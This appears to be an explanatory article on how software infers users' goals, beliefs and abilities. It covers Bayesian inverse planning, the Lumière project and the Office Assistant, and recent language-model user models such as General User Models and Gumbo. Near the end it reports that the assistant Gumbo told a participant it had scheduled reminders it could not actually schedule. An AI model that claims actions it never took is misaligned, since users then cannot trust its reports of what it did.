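# Inferring users' intentions and abilities from their behaviour in human-computer interaction

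## How hidden facts about a user are inferred from behaviour

User modelling is the branch of human-computer interaction in which a computer system estimates facts about the person using it and adapts to them. The estimate is called the user model, whether it is stored or computed afresh. The system can observe some facts directly, such as which button the person pressed, but most of the useful ones are hidden and must be inferred. For example, a person using a word processor might open the Insert menu three times in ten seconds, choose nothing, and stop. The program's log would show the menu opening and closing three times, then no further activity, and several explanations would fit that record.

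| Explanation | Kind of hidden fact | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| She is looking for the command that makes a chart | Intent | Pointing out the command |
| She has forgotten where the command is | Belief, and the memory behind it | Showing its location |
| She cannot read the labels | Ability | Larger text |
| She is frustrated and has given up | Emotional state | A simpler route, or no interruption |
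| A colleague has called her away | None: the cause lies outside the program | Nothing |

Intent is what the user is trying to bring about, from the next click to a purpose that lasts for years. Belief is what she takes to be true, which may be false. Ability covers what she can perceive, remember, plan and carry out. Researchers usually express it as capability parameters, which are numbers such as the probability that she recalls an item or the time her eyes rest on a word. Emotional state is how she feels during the interaction. Several of these can apply at once, since a person may want a chart, be unable to find the command and be annoyed about it.

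Forgetting belongs under two of these headings, because the user doesn't currently know where the command is and the reason is a failure of memory. To help her now, a program only needs to infer that she doesn't know, but to decide whether to put the command on a permanent toolbar, it also needs some idea of how good her memory is.

Each kind of fact can also be temporary or lasting. A user may be unable to read a label for an hour because of sunlight on the screen, or every day because of low vision. Someone may be irritated this afternoon without being an irritable person. A system should soon discard its estimate of a temporary state, but it can draw on months of evidence to estimate a lasting trait. If it mistook the effect of sunlight for low vision, it would keep the text enlarged for months after the glare had gone.

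### What systems record

Most programs can log time-stamped clicks, keystrokes, scrolling, cursor movements and menu selections. Some systems also capture images of the screen, eye movements from a tracker, signals from a camera or wristband, and what the user types or says to an assistant. Systems can also ask users questions, though people seldom correct an answer they gave at registration.

It helps to separate what a person chose in such records from how she carried out the choice. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, analysed 400 older adults who talked an assessor through a shopping route around a supermarket, a task that clinicians use to screen for cognitive decline. They described each person with one parameter for how strongly her choices favoured the better moves and four for the effort around them: speaking time, number of characters,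 number of dialogue turns and length of pauses. They then generated pairs of artificial records with matching totals but different parameters. The totals distinguished the two groups no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the choice parameter scored 0.93 and the effort parameters 0.99. Because the same model generated and analysed these records, the scores show that choice and effort are separable in principle but are weaker evidence about real speakers.

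Research on inferring goals from actions goes back to work on plan recognition in the 1970s and 1980s. Logic-based versions could list every plan consistent with a person's actions but could not determine which was more likely. Probabilistic versions followed, including Microsoft's Lumière project of the 1990s, which the next section describes. In 2009 Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum applied the probabilistic approach to how human observers infer other people's goals. According to *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015), Bayesian inference over a model of planning accurately predicts these observers' judgements.

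### Forward models and their inversion

A forward model starts from assumed goals, beliefs and abilities and predicts behaviour. It answers questions like "if she wanted a chart, how probable is it that she would open the Insert menu?" Inverse inference runs the model backwards, from the behaviour to the hidden facts that would explain it. Bayes' rule makes the step exact:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

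P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the action is observed. P(action | goal), the likelihood, comes from the forward model. The left-hand side, P(goal | action), is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the action is observed. P(action) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the goals under consideration, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

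Suppose a program assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to the goal "make a chart" and 0.8 to "format text". People who want a chart open the Insert menu next with probability 0.6, and people who want to format text do so with probability 0.1. The user opens Insert. Multiplying each goal's prior by the probability of that action gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the chart and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for formatting. These add up to 0.20, so the posterior probability of the chart goal is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, which makes it the more likely of the two.

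The prior strongly affects the result. If only 5% of users wanted charts, the same click would put the probability that this user wants one at 0.24. Designers can estimate priors from usage counts if they have them, and otherwise need to assume them. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) starts from equal probabilities, whereas *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives a higher prior to goals that the agent can reach with less effort.

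The update repeats with every new action, each posterior serving as the next prior. A second opening of Insert would raise the probability that she wants a chart from 0.6 to 0.9, and a third would raise it to 0.98. The simple model goes wrong here because it treats the three openings as independent evidence. A person who wanted a chart and could find the command would have clicked it the first time, so repeatedly opening the menu and closing it without a choice is evidence that something is in her way. A program whose list contains only "make a chart" and "format text" can't account for that evidence, or for the colleague at the door. It keeps raising the probability of a chart instead of inferring what is stopping her.

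A user's beliefs, like her goals, are hidden and have to be inferred. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models an agent that observes the world, updates its beliefs, and picks an action that suits its goal given those beliefs. Inverting this model gives a probability for each combination of goal and belief from the observed actions. For example, someone who keeps opening the Format menu might want to format text, or she might want a chart and believe that charts are under Format. If she wants a chart, a model without beliefs would have to treat her clicks as carelessness.

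*Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) treats emotions as influences on goals and beliefs, which in turn produce actions. On this account, frustration appears in the log as a departure from the actions otherwise expected given the user's goal and beliefs. A system therefore could not infer frustration from three menu openings alone. It would first need to know or infer the user's goal and beliefs, over at least two steps.

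### Boltzmann rationality

The likelihoods in the chart example came from nowhere in particular. The most common way to compute them is the Boltzmann choice rule, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

The probability that a person chooses an action is the exponential of β times the action's value to them, divided by the sum of the same exponential over all available actions. The parameter β measures how reliably people choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. If there are two options and one is worth 1 unit more than the other, people pick the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

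The rule can produce the 0.6 from the chart example. Suppose the program has seven menus, and all except Insert are equally useless for making a chart. The probability of choosing Insert is then 0.6 when β times the difference in value between Insert and any other menu is about 2.2. This probability determines only the product, so a careful user with a mild preference looks the same as a careless one with a strong preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires calibration with a reward function that is already known (see "Why behaviour alone does not separate intent from ability").

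The choice of β also determines how much one mistaken click changes the system's estimate of the user's goal. If a user who wants a chart opens Format by mistake and the product is 2.2, the probability that they want a chart falls from 0.2 to about 0.03, and a few later clicks can restore it. If the product is 10 for both goals, the system is assuming that users almost never make mistakes, so the probability falls to about one in 90,000 and the system almost rules out the true goal.

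Two arguments support using an exponential rather than some other rising curve. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, builds on one that Duncan Luce made in 1959. Suppose that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer. Call that ratio ψ(d) for a difference d. With three options, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third, so ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). If better options are always more probable, only an exponential satisfies this. Pitis offers the result as a standard for designing artificial agents, not as a finding about people. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same rule by assuming that a person settles for a result somewhat short of the best. Among all the choice patterns with that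 average shortfall, the Boltzmann rule is the most random, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

The premise about "whatever else is on offer" often fails in software because modern interfaces are full of duplicates, with the same command in a menu, on a toolbar and behind a keyboard shortcut. Suppose a chart command and a table command are equally attractive, so that each has a probability of one half. If the designer adds a second, identical chart button, the rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third. The chart's total share rises to two thirds, although nobody wants charts any more than before. *LESS is More* (2020) discusses this duplicates problem and one repair, in which the person first picks an attribute and then an option that has it.

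A deeper weakness is that many of people's departures from their best option are systematic, while a fixed β treats them all as uniform, random noise, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists loss aversion, anchoring on a first number and misjudged probabilities as examples, and argues that random noise cannot represent them. A user who overlooks the lower half of a long menu makes the same mistake every time, but a lower β would wrongly predict scattered errors everywhere.

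Some models therefore represent the source of an error. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (2021) distinguishes between mistaken goals, plans cut short by limited thinking, and slips in carrying out a plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a little, act, and plan again. Its method recovered goals even from sequences of actions that failed or doubled back, as the person at the Insert menu did, and was more accurate than Bayesian methods that don't model limited planning.

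### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, a number that scores outcomes, from behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem early on in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They set it in a Markov decision process, which describes a task by its possible states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving between states, and the rewards. They characterised every reward function under which the agent's behaviour would be optimal, then derived three algorithms. Later versions commonly replace strict optimality with the Boltzmann rule. A reward function can express trade-offs as well as a single goal, so the method can reveal more than the chart example did. For example, a person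 who checks the print preview before every print job shows how much time she will spend to avoid an error.

### Computational rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer what someone wants, usually by taking her abilities as known. Computational rationality defines good behaviour as the best she can do given her abilities. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, specify a theory by an environment, a utility function (what counts as success, and how much) and a bounded machine, meaning a mind with particular limits on memory, perception and speed. The theory's prediction is the behaviour of the best program that machine could run. Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes (2022), in *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction*, apply this to computer use, proposing that people do what is best for them within the limits of their cognition and their experience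 of the task.

In menu search, for example, a user sees only a small part of the menu sharply at any moment, and each eye movement takes time. The textbook chapter *Rationality* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) illustrates the problem with a reward of 100 for finding the target and a penalty of 1 for each wrong item looked at. A simulated user then learns a strategy through practice, typically over millions of attempts, rather than being programmed with one. It learns to scan a randomly ordered menu item by item, and the theory predicts that it will jump towards the right letter in an alphabetical one.

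Inferring a user's parameters from such a simulation is harder than in the chart example, because no formula gives the likelihood of the data. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016) uses only the times at which people clicked menu items to estimate parameters such as how long their eyes rested on an item and how likely they were to recall the menu's contents. The method proposes values for these parameters, trains a simulated user with those values, generates click times, and measures how far they are from the real ones. Values receive a high posterior probability if they produce click times close to the real ones and are plausible given prior knowledge. Each simulation took several hours, so the researchers used a variant of the method that picks the most informative values to try next.

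The approach explains some behaviour that the Boltzmann rule would treat as noise. A user who always copies through the menu and never learns the shortcut may be choosing sensibly, if learning it would take more effort than she expects it to save. The explanation's accuracy depends on the limits the modeller assumes, and it fits first-time users less well than people who have had time to adapt.

A simulated user can also help predict behaviour after an interface changes, when past click frequencies are a poor guide. If the program moves the chart command to a new toolbar, for example, the modeller can retrain the simulated user in the new layout and make a new prediction. Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023), in *Towards machines that understand people*, argue that a cooperative system needs to be able to make such predictions, because people change their behaviour in response to what the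 system does.

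## Inferring a user's immediate goal inside one program

An immediate goal is the task or subtask that a user is working on, such as making a chart from a column of figures. A need is the information or automated action that would help her finish it with less time or effort. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) treats the two separately because a user's needs depend on her competence as well as her goal. Someone who makes charts every day may need no help from the program, while a beginner with the same goal needs to be told where to find the command.

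A user's explicit request for help, typed or spoken, is strong evidence of what she needs, but the program still has to interpret it. Steven Sinofsky, in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a memoir of his work on Microsoft Office, gives the example of a user who asks how to "hide the elephants in Word" and means the paragraph marks (¶).

A system can also predict a user's next action without knowing her goal. Suppose two people each copy a column of sales figures. One is about to chart them on a new sheet, and the other wants a spare copy before she tries a risky formula. A program can correctly predict that both will paste next. That is enough to justify showing them the keyboard shortcut for pasting, as Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko had an experimental assistant do in *Be Quiet?*. But the prediction doesn't help the program decide whether to offer a chart. Pasting is about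 equally probable under either goal, so seeing a user paste hardly changes the probability of either one.

### The Lumière user study

Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993 to infer the goals and needs of people using software, starting with the Excel spreadsheet program. The researchers first wanted to know whether people who knew Excel well could guess a user's goal by watching her screen. If this was hard for experts, it would probably be hard for a program too.

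The researchers ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the computer. Volunteers with varying experience of Excel worked through spreadsheet tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would track their activity and occasionally guess how to help. In fact, experts in another room watched each volunteer's screen, including the mouse movements and typing, and wrote advice that appeared on a second monitor beside the volunteer. The experts did not know what the tasks were. Volunteers and experts both thought aloud while cameras recorded them.

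The experts could identify users' goals, but with difficulty. They were usually unsure what the user was trying to do and whether a particular piece of help would be worthwhile, and sometimes they understood the goal only after a period of confusion. Horvitz and colleagues do not report how often the experts were right, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make than of how common those mistakes are.

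An expert's wrong guess could reinforce itself. The volunteer often read the advice carefully and began trying out the feature it described, even though she knew the help system was experimental. The expert took her use of the feature as confirmation of the guess and gave more advice along the same lines, so both could end up spending their time on the wrong problem.

Bayes' rule shows what went wrong. In the chart example from the previous section, opening the Insert menu raised the probability of the chart goal from 0.2 to 0.6, because people who want a chart are six times as likely to open it as people who want to format text. Suppose instead that a message has just recommended the Insert menu. People who want a chart might then open it with probability 0.8, and people who want to format text might open it with probability 0.6, because they trust the advice or are curious. The posterior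 for the chart goal is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48) = 0.25, hardly more than the prior of 0.2. A program that makes suggestions therefore needs different likelihoods for the actions that follow them, or it will repeat the experts' mistake.

With practice, the experts became more cautious about offering advice. They broke it into small steps and made it conditional ("if you are trying to do x, then..."), which makes it easier for a user with a different goal to ignore.

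Users' own opinions are also a weak check. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004) had 51 students edit a document with an animated assistant controlled by a hidden person. For one group, the assistant answered two in every five questions wrongly. When the researchers asked these students about the wrong answers, they often blamed themselves, for example for phrasing a question badly or not speaking clearly enough. A designer who relied on complaints would have missed many of these errors.

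### From clicks to evidence

The Lumière study also showed which clues the experts used. One was search, such as exploring several menus or clicking on parts of the screen that do nothing. Another was what the researchers called introspection, a sudden pause after activity or a marked slowdown. A third was trying to reverse an unwanted effect by choosing Undo, or by closing a dialog box soon after opening it. A fourth was taking a long route to a result that a shortcut would have given. The experts also noticed where users' attention rested, such as on a selected object, and drew on the document's content, although the first Lumière systems mostly left content out. The person in the previous section who opened the Insert menu three times, chose nothing and stopped would have shown signs of search followed by introspection.

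To detect these clues, the researchers worked with Excel's developers to obtain a special version that reported low-level events, such as which menus and dialog boxes the user opened and which cells or charts she selected. The researchers then wrote a small language for defining patterns in those events. It could count how often something happened within a given time, check whether events came in a particular order, or detect that the user had done nothing for a number of seconds. Designers combined these tests into higher-level events such as "menu surfing", "mouse meandering" and "menu jitter". Menu surfing might mean, for instance, opening menus at least three times in ten seconds without choosing anything. The language could also group different ways of doing the same thing, so that saving from the toolbar and saving from the keyboard both counted as "file saved".

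A pattern defined in seconds can misrepresent people who work slowly. A ten-second gap may indicate trouble in someone who normally issues a command every two seconds, but it is unremarkable in someone who issues one every eight. The language could therefore adjust its time limits to each user's average rate.

### The Bayesian network

Lumière combined the clues in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. In one small example, whether the user would welcome help depends on her expertise and the difficulty of the task. If she would welcome help, she is more likely to have been searching through menus and to pause. But she may also pause because something unrelated to her work has distracted her, so the network includes distraction as a second cause of pausing.

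Some invented figures show why the second cause matters. Suppose a user needs help with probability 0.2 and, independently, is distracted with probability 0.1. A distracted user pauses with probability 0.9 whether or not she needs help. An undistracted user pauses with probability 0.5 if she needs help and 0.05 if she doesn't. If the network ignored distraction, a pause would raise the probability that she needs help from 0.2 to 0.71. With distraction included, a pause raises it only to 0.5. If a camera then showed that a colleague had walked in, the probability would return to 0.2, because the distraction explains the pause. Evidence of menu surfing would raise it again, since a colleague's visit doesn't explain why she was searching the menus.

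The full Excel prototype covered about 40 problems that users run into. It calculated the probability of each possible need and, separately, the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. When she typed a question, it searched her words for about 600 terms and combined that evidence with the evidence from her actions. It offered help unasked when the probability that she wanted it passed a threshold she could adjust (see "When an estimate is certain enough to act on"). In one demonstration, the user searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused, and a small window of suggestions appeared.

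### How old evidence fades

A menu that the user opened an hour ago is weak evidence of what she wants now. The researchers tried modelling how her goals change from moment to moment, but this makes the network considerably more complex. They also developed a simpler method, which they used in the Excel prototype. It infers only the user's present goal and lets the likelihood of each past action depend on how long ago it happened.

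For selected kinds of evidence, experts set a horizon, during which the evidence keeps its full effect, and a rate of decay after that. If the decay is exponential, the rate can be expressed as a half-life, which Horvitz and colleagues counted in user actions. As an observation ages, its likelihood under each goal moves towards the likelihood of not having made the observation at all:

likelihood after n actions = q + (p − q) × ½^((n − horizon) / half-life)

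Here p is the probability of the action given the goal, and q is the probability of not seeing that action. The formula applies once the horizon has passed. The paper gives no values for the horizon or half-life, so this example assumes a horizon of three actions and a half-life of five. The other figures come from the chart example, with a prior of 0.2 for the chart.

| Actions since the user opened Insert | Likelihood if she wants a chart | Likelihood if she wants to format text | Probability that she wants a chart |
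|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Very many | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

After eight actions, the click is no longer evidence for either goal, and the probability that the user wants a chart is back at its prior. It then keeps falling, because someone who wanted a chart would probably have opened Insert more recently. The click's age is counted in actions, so the evidence doesn't weaken while the user is on the phone.

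Evidence about a goal should decay because goals change, but evidence about a stable fact should accumulate. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, Zhang, Wu and Jokinen (2024) asked ten people to judge which of two charging stations a robot preferred, using five pictures of its routes. In one task the robot kept choosing the red station, but the red station was always closer, and only the last picture revealed that it preferred the blue one. Their model carried its posterior forward from each picture to the next without decay. Across eight such tasks, it accounted for 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Lumière also treated competence differently from goals, keeping a permanent profile of it based on the tasks the user had completed and the help topics she had read.

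### What the Office Assistant kept and dropped

Microsoft released Office 97 in January 1997 with an animated helper called the Office Assistant. Its default character was a paper clip named Clippit, soon known as Clippy. The Assistant was based on the Lumière prototype and kept its Bayesian inference about users' goals, but left out much of the rest.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
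|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each application |
| Actions used as evidence | Combinations of events over time | A small set of simple, recent actions |
| User's competence | Permanent profile | None |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Interpreted without it |
| Unrequested help | When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold | When a simple rule was triggered |

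The last row is relevant to a common explanation for the Assistant's failure, that people disliked it because its artificial intelligence guessed badly and kept interrupting them. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that the Bayesian system ran only when the user turned to the Assistant for help. The Office team added separate rules that made the character appear with tips, which the researchers worried at the time would be distracting. Sinofsky, who like Horvitz was defending his own work, puts more of the blame on the inference itself. He says it "proved inadequate" because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment. He also objects to Horvitz's suggestion that the product failed because it used too little of the research.

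The accounts agree more closely on the best-known interruption. If a user started a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, the Assistant displayed a message saying that she seemed to be writing a letter and offering help. Sinofsky calls this the main mistake, and adds that accepting the offer launched a very complicated series of options. Luke Swartz, who studied the Assistant for his undergraduate thesis at Stanford, also considered the letter feature its main fault, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. The guess about the goal was probably right most of the time, since people who type "Dear" and a name usually are writing a letter, but not all of them needed help. One student told the newspaper that he had "learned how to write letters in grade two". In Lumière's network, his expertise would have counted against offering help,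 but the Assistant's letter rule did not use it.

People can welcome help they didn't ask for. In Xiao and colleagues' *Be Quiet?*, 49 students learned an unfamiliar text editor with either a printed manual, an assistant that answered questions, or an assistant that also volunteered suggestions. A hidden person ran both assistants and suggested each command at most once, and only if the student hadn't already used it or asked about it. Of the 15 students who received suggestions, 12 liked them, even though all the participants knew Clippy and had decidedly negative opinions of it. Of the 18 whose assistant only answered questions, just four thought they would welcome suggestions; the others may have been imagining Clippy. The suggestions did not make students measurably faster. Because they were chosen by a person who knew the tasks, the experiment shows how people respond to a very good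 assistant.

Wrong guesses may not always annoy people. In the 2004 experiment by Xiao and colleagues, half of the assistant's suggestions to one group of students were irrelevant, while the suggestions to four other groups were all relevant. Ratings of how annoying the assistant was did not differ significantly, possibly because it spoke its suggestions, so students could ignore them and carry on. The group given irrelevant suggestions rated them 4.2 out of 7 for usefulness, against 4.6 to 5.3 in the other groups, but with only about ten students in each group, chance could easily account for differences of that size. Four students complained that Clippy, by contrast, used a dialog box that they had to deal with. The Lumière prototype's window was easier to ignore because it disappeared after a while with a short apology.

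Some of the dislike was for the character itself. Swartz's thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, found that the Assistant's appearance, its manners and the labels people attached to it all influenced how they responded. In both text-editor experiments, some students said they liked the Assistant better as a cat or a dog. The researchers had also made early animations of a character, and Horvitz's *Demonstration of Lumiere (1995)* discussed using Lumière's inferences to drive "social" interfaces.

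The evidence suggests that the Assistant did more damage by offering unneeded help, in a form that was hard to ignore, than by guessing users' goals wrongly. None of these studies compared the rules in Office with Lumière's method of deciding when to interrupt, so they can't show whether people would have liked a more faithful version of the prototype.

### Recent work with language models

Recent systems replace the hand-built network with language models that can interpret screenshots as well as text. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that takes a finished sequence of actions in an app or on a website and writes a sentence describing what the user was trying to do. One model summarises each step, using the screens immediately before and after it for context. A second model combines the summaries into a statement of intent. The first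 model tended to speculate about the user's purpose, so the researchers gave it a separate field for its guesses and discarded that field.

This division of labour let a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, score higher than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on a set of website tasks and about the same on a set of Android tasks. The main score comes from splitting each statement of intent into separate facts, such as booking a flight, flying to Los Angeles and leaving on Friday, and checking how many match the true intent.

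Even people don't always agree on what a user intended. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which intents that different people wrote for the same sequence of actions matched in only 80% of cases on the web and 76% on phones, and they suggest treating these figures as a practical upper limit for the task. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since a user who picks a flight may have wanted the low price or the departure time. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, the task is to delete all emails from a particular sender, but there aren't any, so nothing in the recorded actions would show that the goal was to delete something.

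These results also come from an easier problem than Lumière's. The system is given the whole sequence after the user has finished, whereas an assistant has to guess the goal while there is still time to help. The people in the recordings were also doing tasks that researchers had given them, so each one had a single, clearly worded goal.

Developers of software agents, which operate programs on a user's behalf, also infer intents to produce training data. Some of their methods don't clearly separate an action from its goal. *ScaleCUA* (2025) includes instructions for a model to infer the user's intention from two consecutive screenshots. In its example, a user taps a date in a budgeting app, and the inferred intention is to see the transactions for that date. This is little more than a description of what the tap did, and it doesn't show whether the user was checking a bill or looking for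 a mistaken payment. *M²-Miner* (2026) has a model write a request that "could be accomplished through this operation path". Such a label can be useful for training an agent, which needs instructions that match actions, but it isn't evidence of what a person wanted.

With a continuous recording, the system also has to work out where one goal ends and the next begins. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which extracts training examples from video tutorials, instructs a model to start a new task only when the user's goal clearly switches. The model receives a transcript of any speech in the video, which makes the switches easier to find than in a silent recording of someone at work.

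*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) draws on two months of phone records from 90 people, who wrote down what they were doing when the system detected that they had switched apps. These intentions are therefore the users' own accounts. The researchers added sequences generated with language models, bringing the total to 72,511 intentions across 52 apps. They separately tested how well the system could name the intention behind a series of actions, predict the user's next intention, and carry out an intention the user had confirmed. Training on the data improved scores by 32.0, 10.25 and 6.9 points respectively over the same system without that training. These gains don't measure how often the system was right, and some of the improvement may come from learning patterns specific to the language models that generated part of the data.

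## Inferring long-term purposes from a person's computer use

A person who makes a chart of sales figures usually has a further purpose. She may need it for a report on whether her company should open a second branch. She may care about the report because she hopes to manage that branch, and she may want the job so that she can afford a house near her parents. Researchers have recently built systems that try to infer the longer-term purposes from emails, web browsing or several days of screenshots.

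*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels of purpose. The first three, operations, actions and activities, come from Activity Theory, which classifies behaviour by what it is for. The fourth, strivings, comes from the psychologist Robert Emmons and refers to the pursuits that a person keeps returning to across many projects. The table uses more familiar names for these levels and adds motivation, which other researchers infer separately.

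| Level | Example | Typical duration | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Clicking Insert | A second | The program's log |
| Task | Making a chart of sales figures | Minutes | Usually the finished chart |
| Project | Writing a report on a second branch | Weeks | Her files, calendar or colleagues |
| Motivation | Hoping to manage the new branch | Months | Her own account and her later choices |
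| Life goal | Owning a house near her parents | Years | The same, if she has ever put the goal into words |

Inference gets harder at each level because more purposes fit the same evidence. She might instead be writing the report because she fears that her present office will close, or she might have both motives. Suppose she has only one, that each is equally probable, and that she works late on a given evening with probability 0.6 if she wants the job and 0.5 if she fears the closure. One late evening raises the probability that she wants the job from 0.5 to only 0.55. Ten in a row would raise it to 0.86 if each were independent evidence, but a single deadline could explain all ten.

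Sometimes more data doesn't reveal why a person is doing something. Sapkota and colleagues describe someone who works out in a spreadsheet whether they can afford to live in another city and texts their partner about its schools. This person is clearly planning a move, but the same spreadsheet and messages could come from wanting a stable home for a growing family or from wanting to leave a community where they no longer belong.

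Researchers also have no record of a person's true purpose to check their inferences against. A log shows whether she made a chart, but not why she wanted it. In practice, researchers ask her, and most of the results below depend on what she says.

### General User Models

Lumière, the help system in the previous section, worked inside one program and chose among needs its designers had listed. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes in whatever is on the screen and writes its conclusions about the user as ordinary sentences, called propositions, each with a confidence score. For example, while the first author was writing the paper, the system produced the proposition that the author was struggling with the technical evaluation, with a confidence of 0.5.

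The system takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, transcribes the screen and describes what the user did. An audit step then identifies what information the transcript discloses, whom it is about and who receives it. The audit compares this with what the system has already inferred about the user's habits, and blocks material she would not expect the system to keep. For instance, if she has never shared financial details with anyone, it should block her bank password.

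A language model next explains what the transcript suggests, then writes a proposition. It scores the proposition from 1 to 10 for confidence and for how quickly it will go out of date. "User is eating ice cream" goes out of date sooner than "User is Ph.D. student". In Lumière, experts set such rates by hand.

The system then searches for related propositions, favouring recent ones, and the language model revises them in the light of the new one. In the paper's example, an earlier proposition was that the user periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing, and a new one was that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6. The model merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10, although distraction appeared in neither original. The model writes the new confidence directly, whereas a Bayesian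 update would calculate it from likelihoods.

Other applications can search the propositions, and the user can edit, delete or add to them. In one demonstration, the researchers asked a language model to let through only important notifications. It let through a recipe email and a job advertisement along with a conference registration deadline. When it also received the propositions about the first author, it let through only the deadline. Chatbots also store profiles of their users, but build them mostly from conversations (see "What language models infer about the person they talk to").

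To test accuracy, the researchers had 18 people, mostly from an academic institution, each run the system on their last 200 emails. Each person then judged the accuracy of 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simplified versions. They judged 76% of the full system's propositions accurate, compared with 73% for the version without retrieval and 74% for the version without retrieval or revision, so these steps made no measurable difference to accuracy. However, when participants compared the versions directly, they preferred the full system's propositions 62% of the time, against 46% and 42% for the others.

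Shaikh and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for an accurate proposition, 0 for an inaccurate one). Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. But a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76, the share that participants judged accurate, would have scored 0.18. The confidence scores were still somewhat informative, since participants judged every proposition with the highest confidence accurate. Most of the error came from giving accurate propositions too little confidence.

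Five other people used Gumbo, an assistant that the researchers built on the system, for five days. On the first day, Gumbo only captured their screens. On the other four, it offered suggestions and carried them out as far as it could, using a rule that compares the benefit of a suggestion with the harm of an interruption (see "When an estimate is certain enough to act on"). For example, after the first author received a wedding invitation, Gumbo looked for an affordable place to rent a suit.

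Participants judged 79% of the propositions accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that would come from giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5. The confidence scores may still have ranked the propositions usefully, but an application that treated them as probabilities would have assigned too low a probability to many true propositions.

Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Another 21% were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. One participant especially liked a plan for moving house that took account of her roommate, their budget and their moving date. Gumbo told another participant that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, which it had no way of doing. Two of the five participants wanted to keep the assistant. All five knew the researchers or knew someone who did. Nobody tried a version of Gumbo without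 the user model, so the study can't show how much the propositions contributed.

### From activities to motives and life goals

Many of these propositions describe what a person does or is interested in, but not why. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer the motives. The method starts with factual observations from screenshots. A language model looks for observations from the same day that conflict, recur or seem to share a motive, and writes an "insight" that would explain each group. It then groups the daily insights in the same way to find motives that persist across days.

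One observation can support several insights. If a user juggles administrative tasks and volunteers for extra work in her laboratory, she may tend to take on too much. But she may be using the same tasks to procrastinate if she leaves more important work unfinished. The method allows for both explanations, but the conclusion depends heavily on which observations the language model combines.

Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days, then rated insights from this method and propositions from General User Models, giving 174 ratings in all. On a scale from −3 to 3, the insights scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, and the propositions scored −0.37. For accuracy, the insights scored 1.30 and the propositions 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra depth did not reduce accuracy, because the difference was not statistically significant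 (p = 0.08). With nine participants, that is weak evidence that accuracy stayed the same. The researchers had expected some loss, since an interpretation can be wrong even when the observations behind it are right.

For example, General User Models produced the statement "P9 is an active PhD applicant for the 2025 cycle", which an application form could confirm. For the same participant, the new method produced a statement that she acts decisively when helping others but avoids decisions about her own career, a pattern that no document could confirm.

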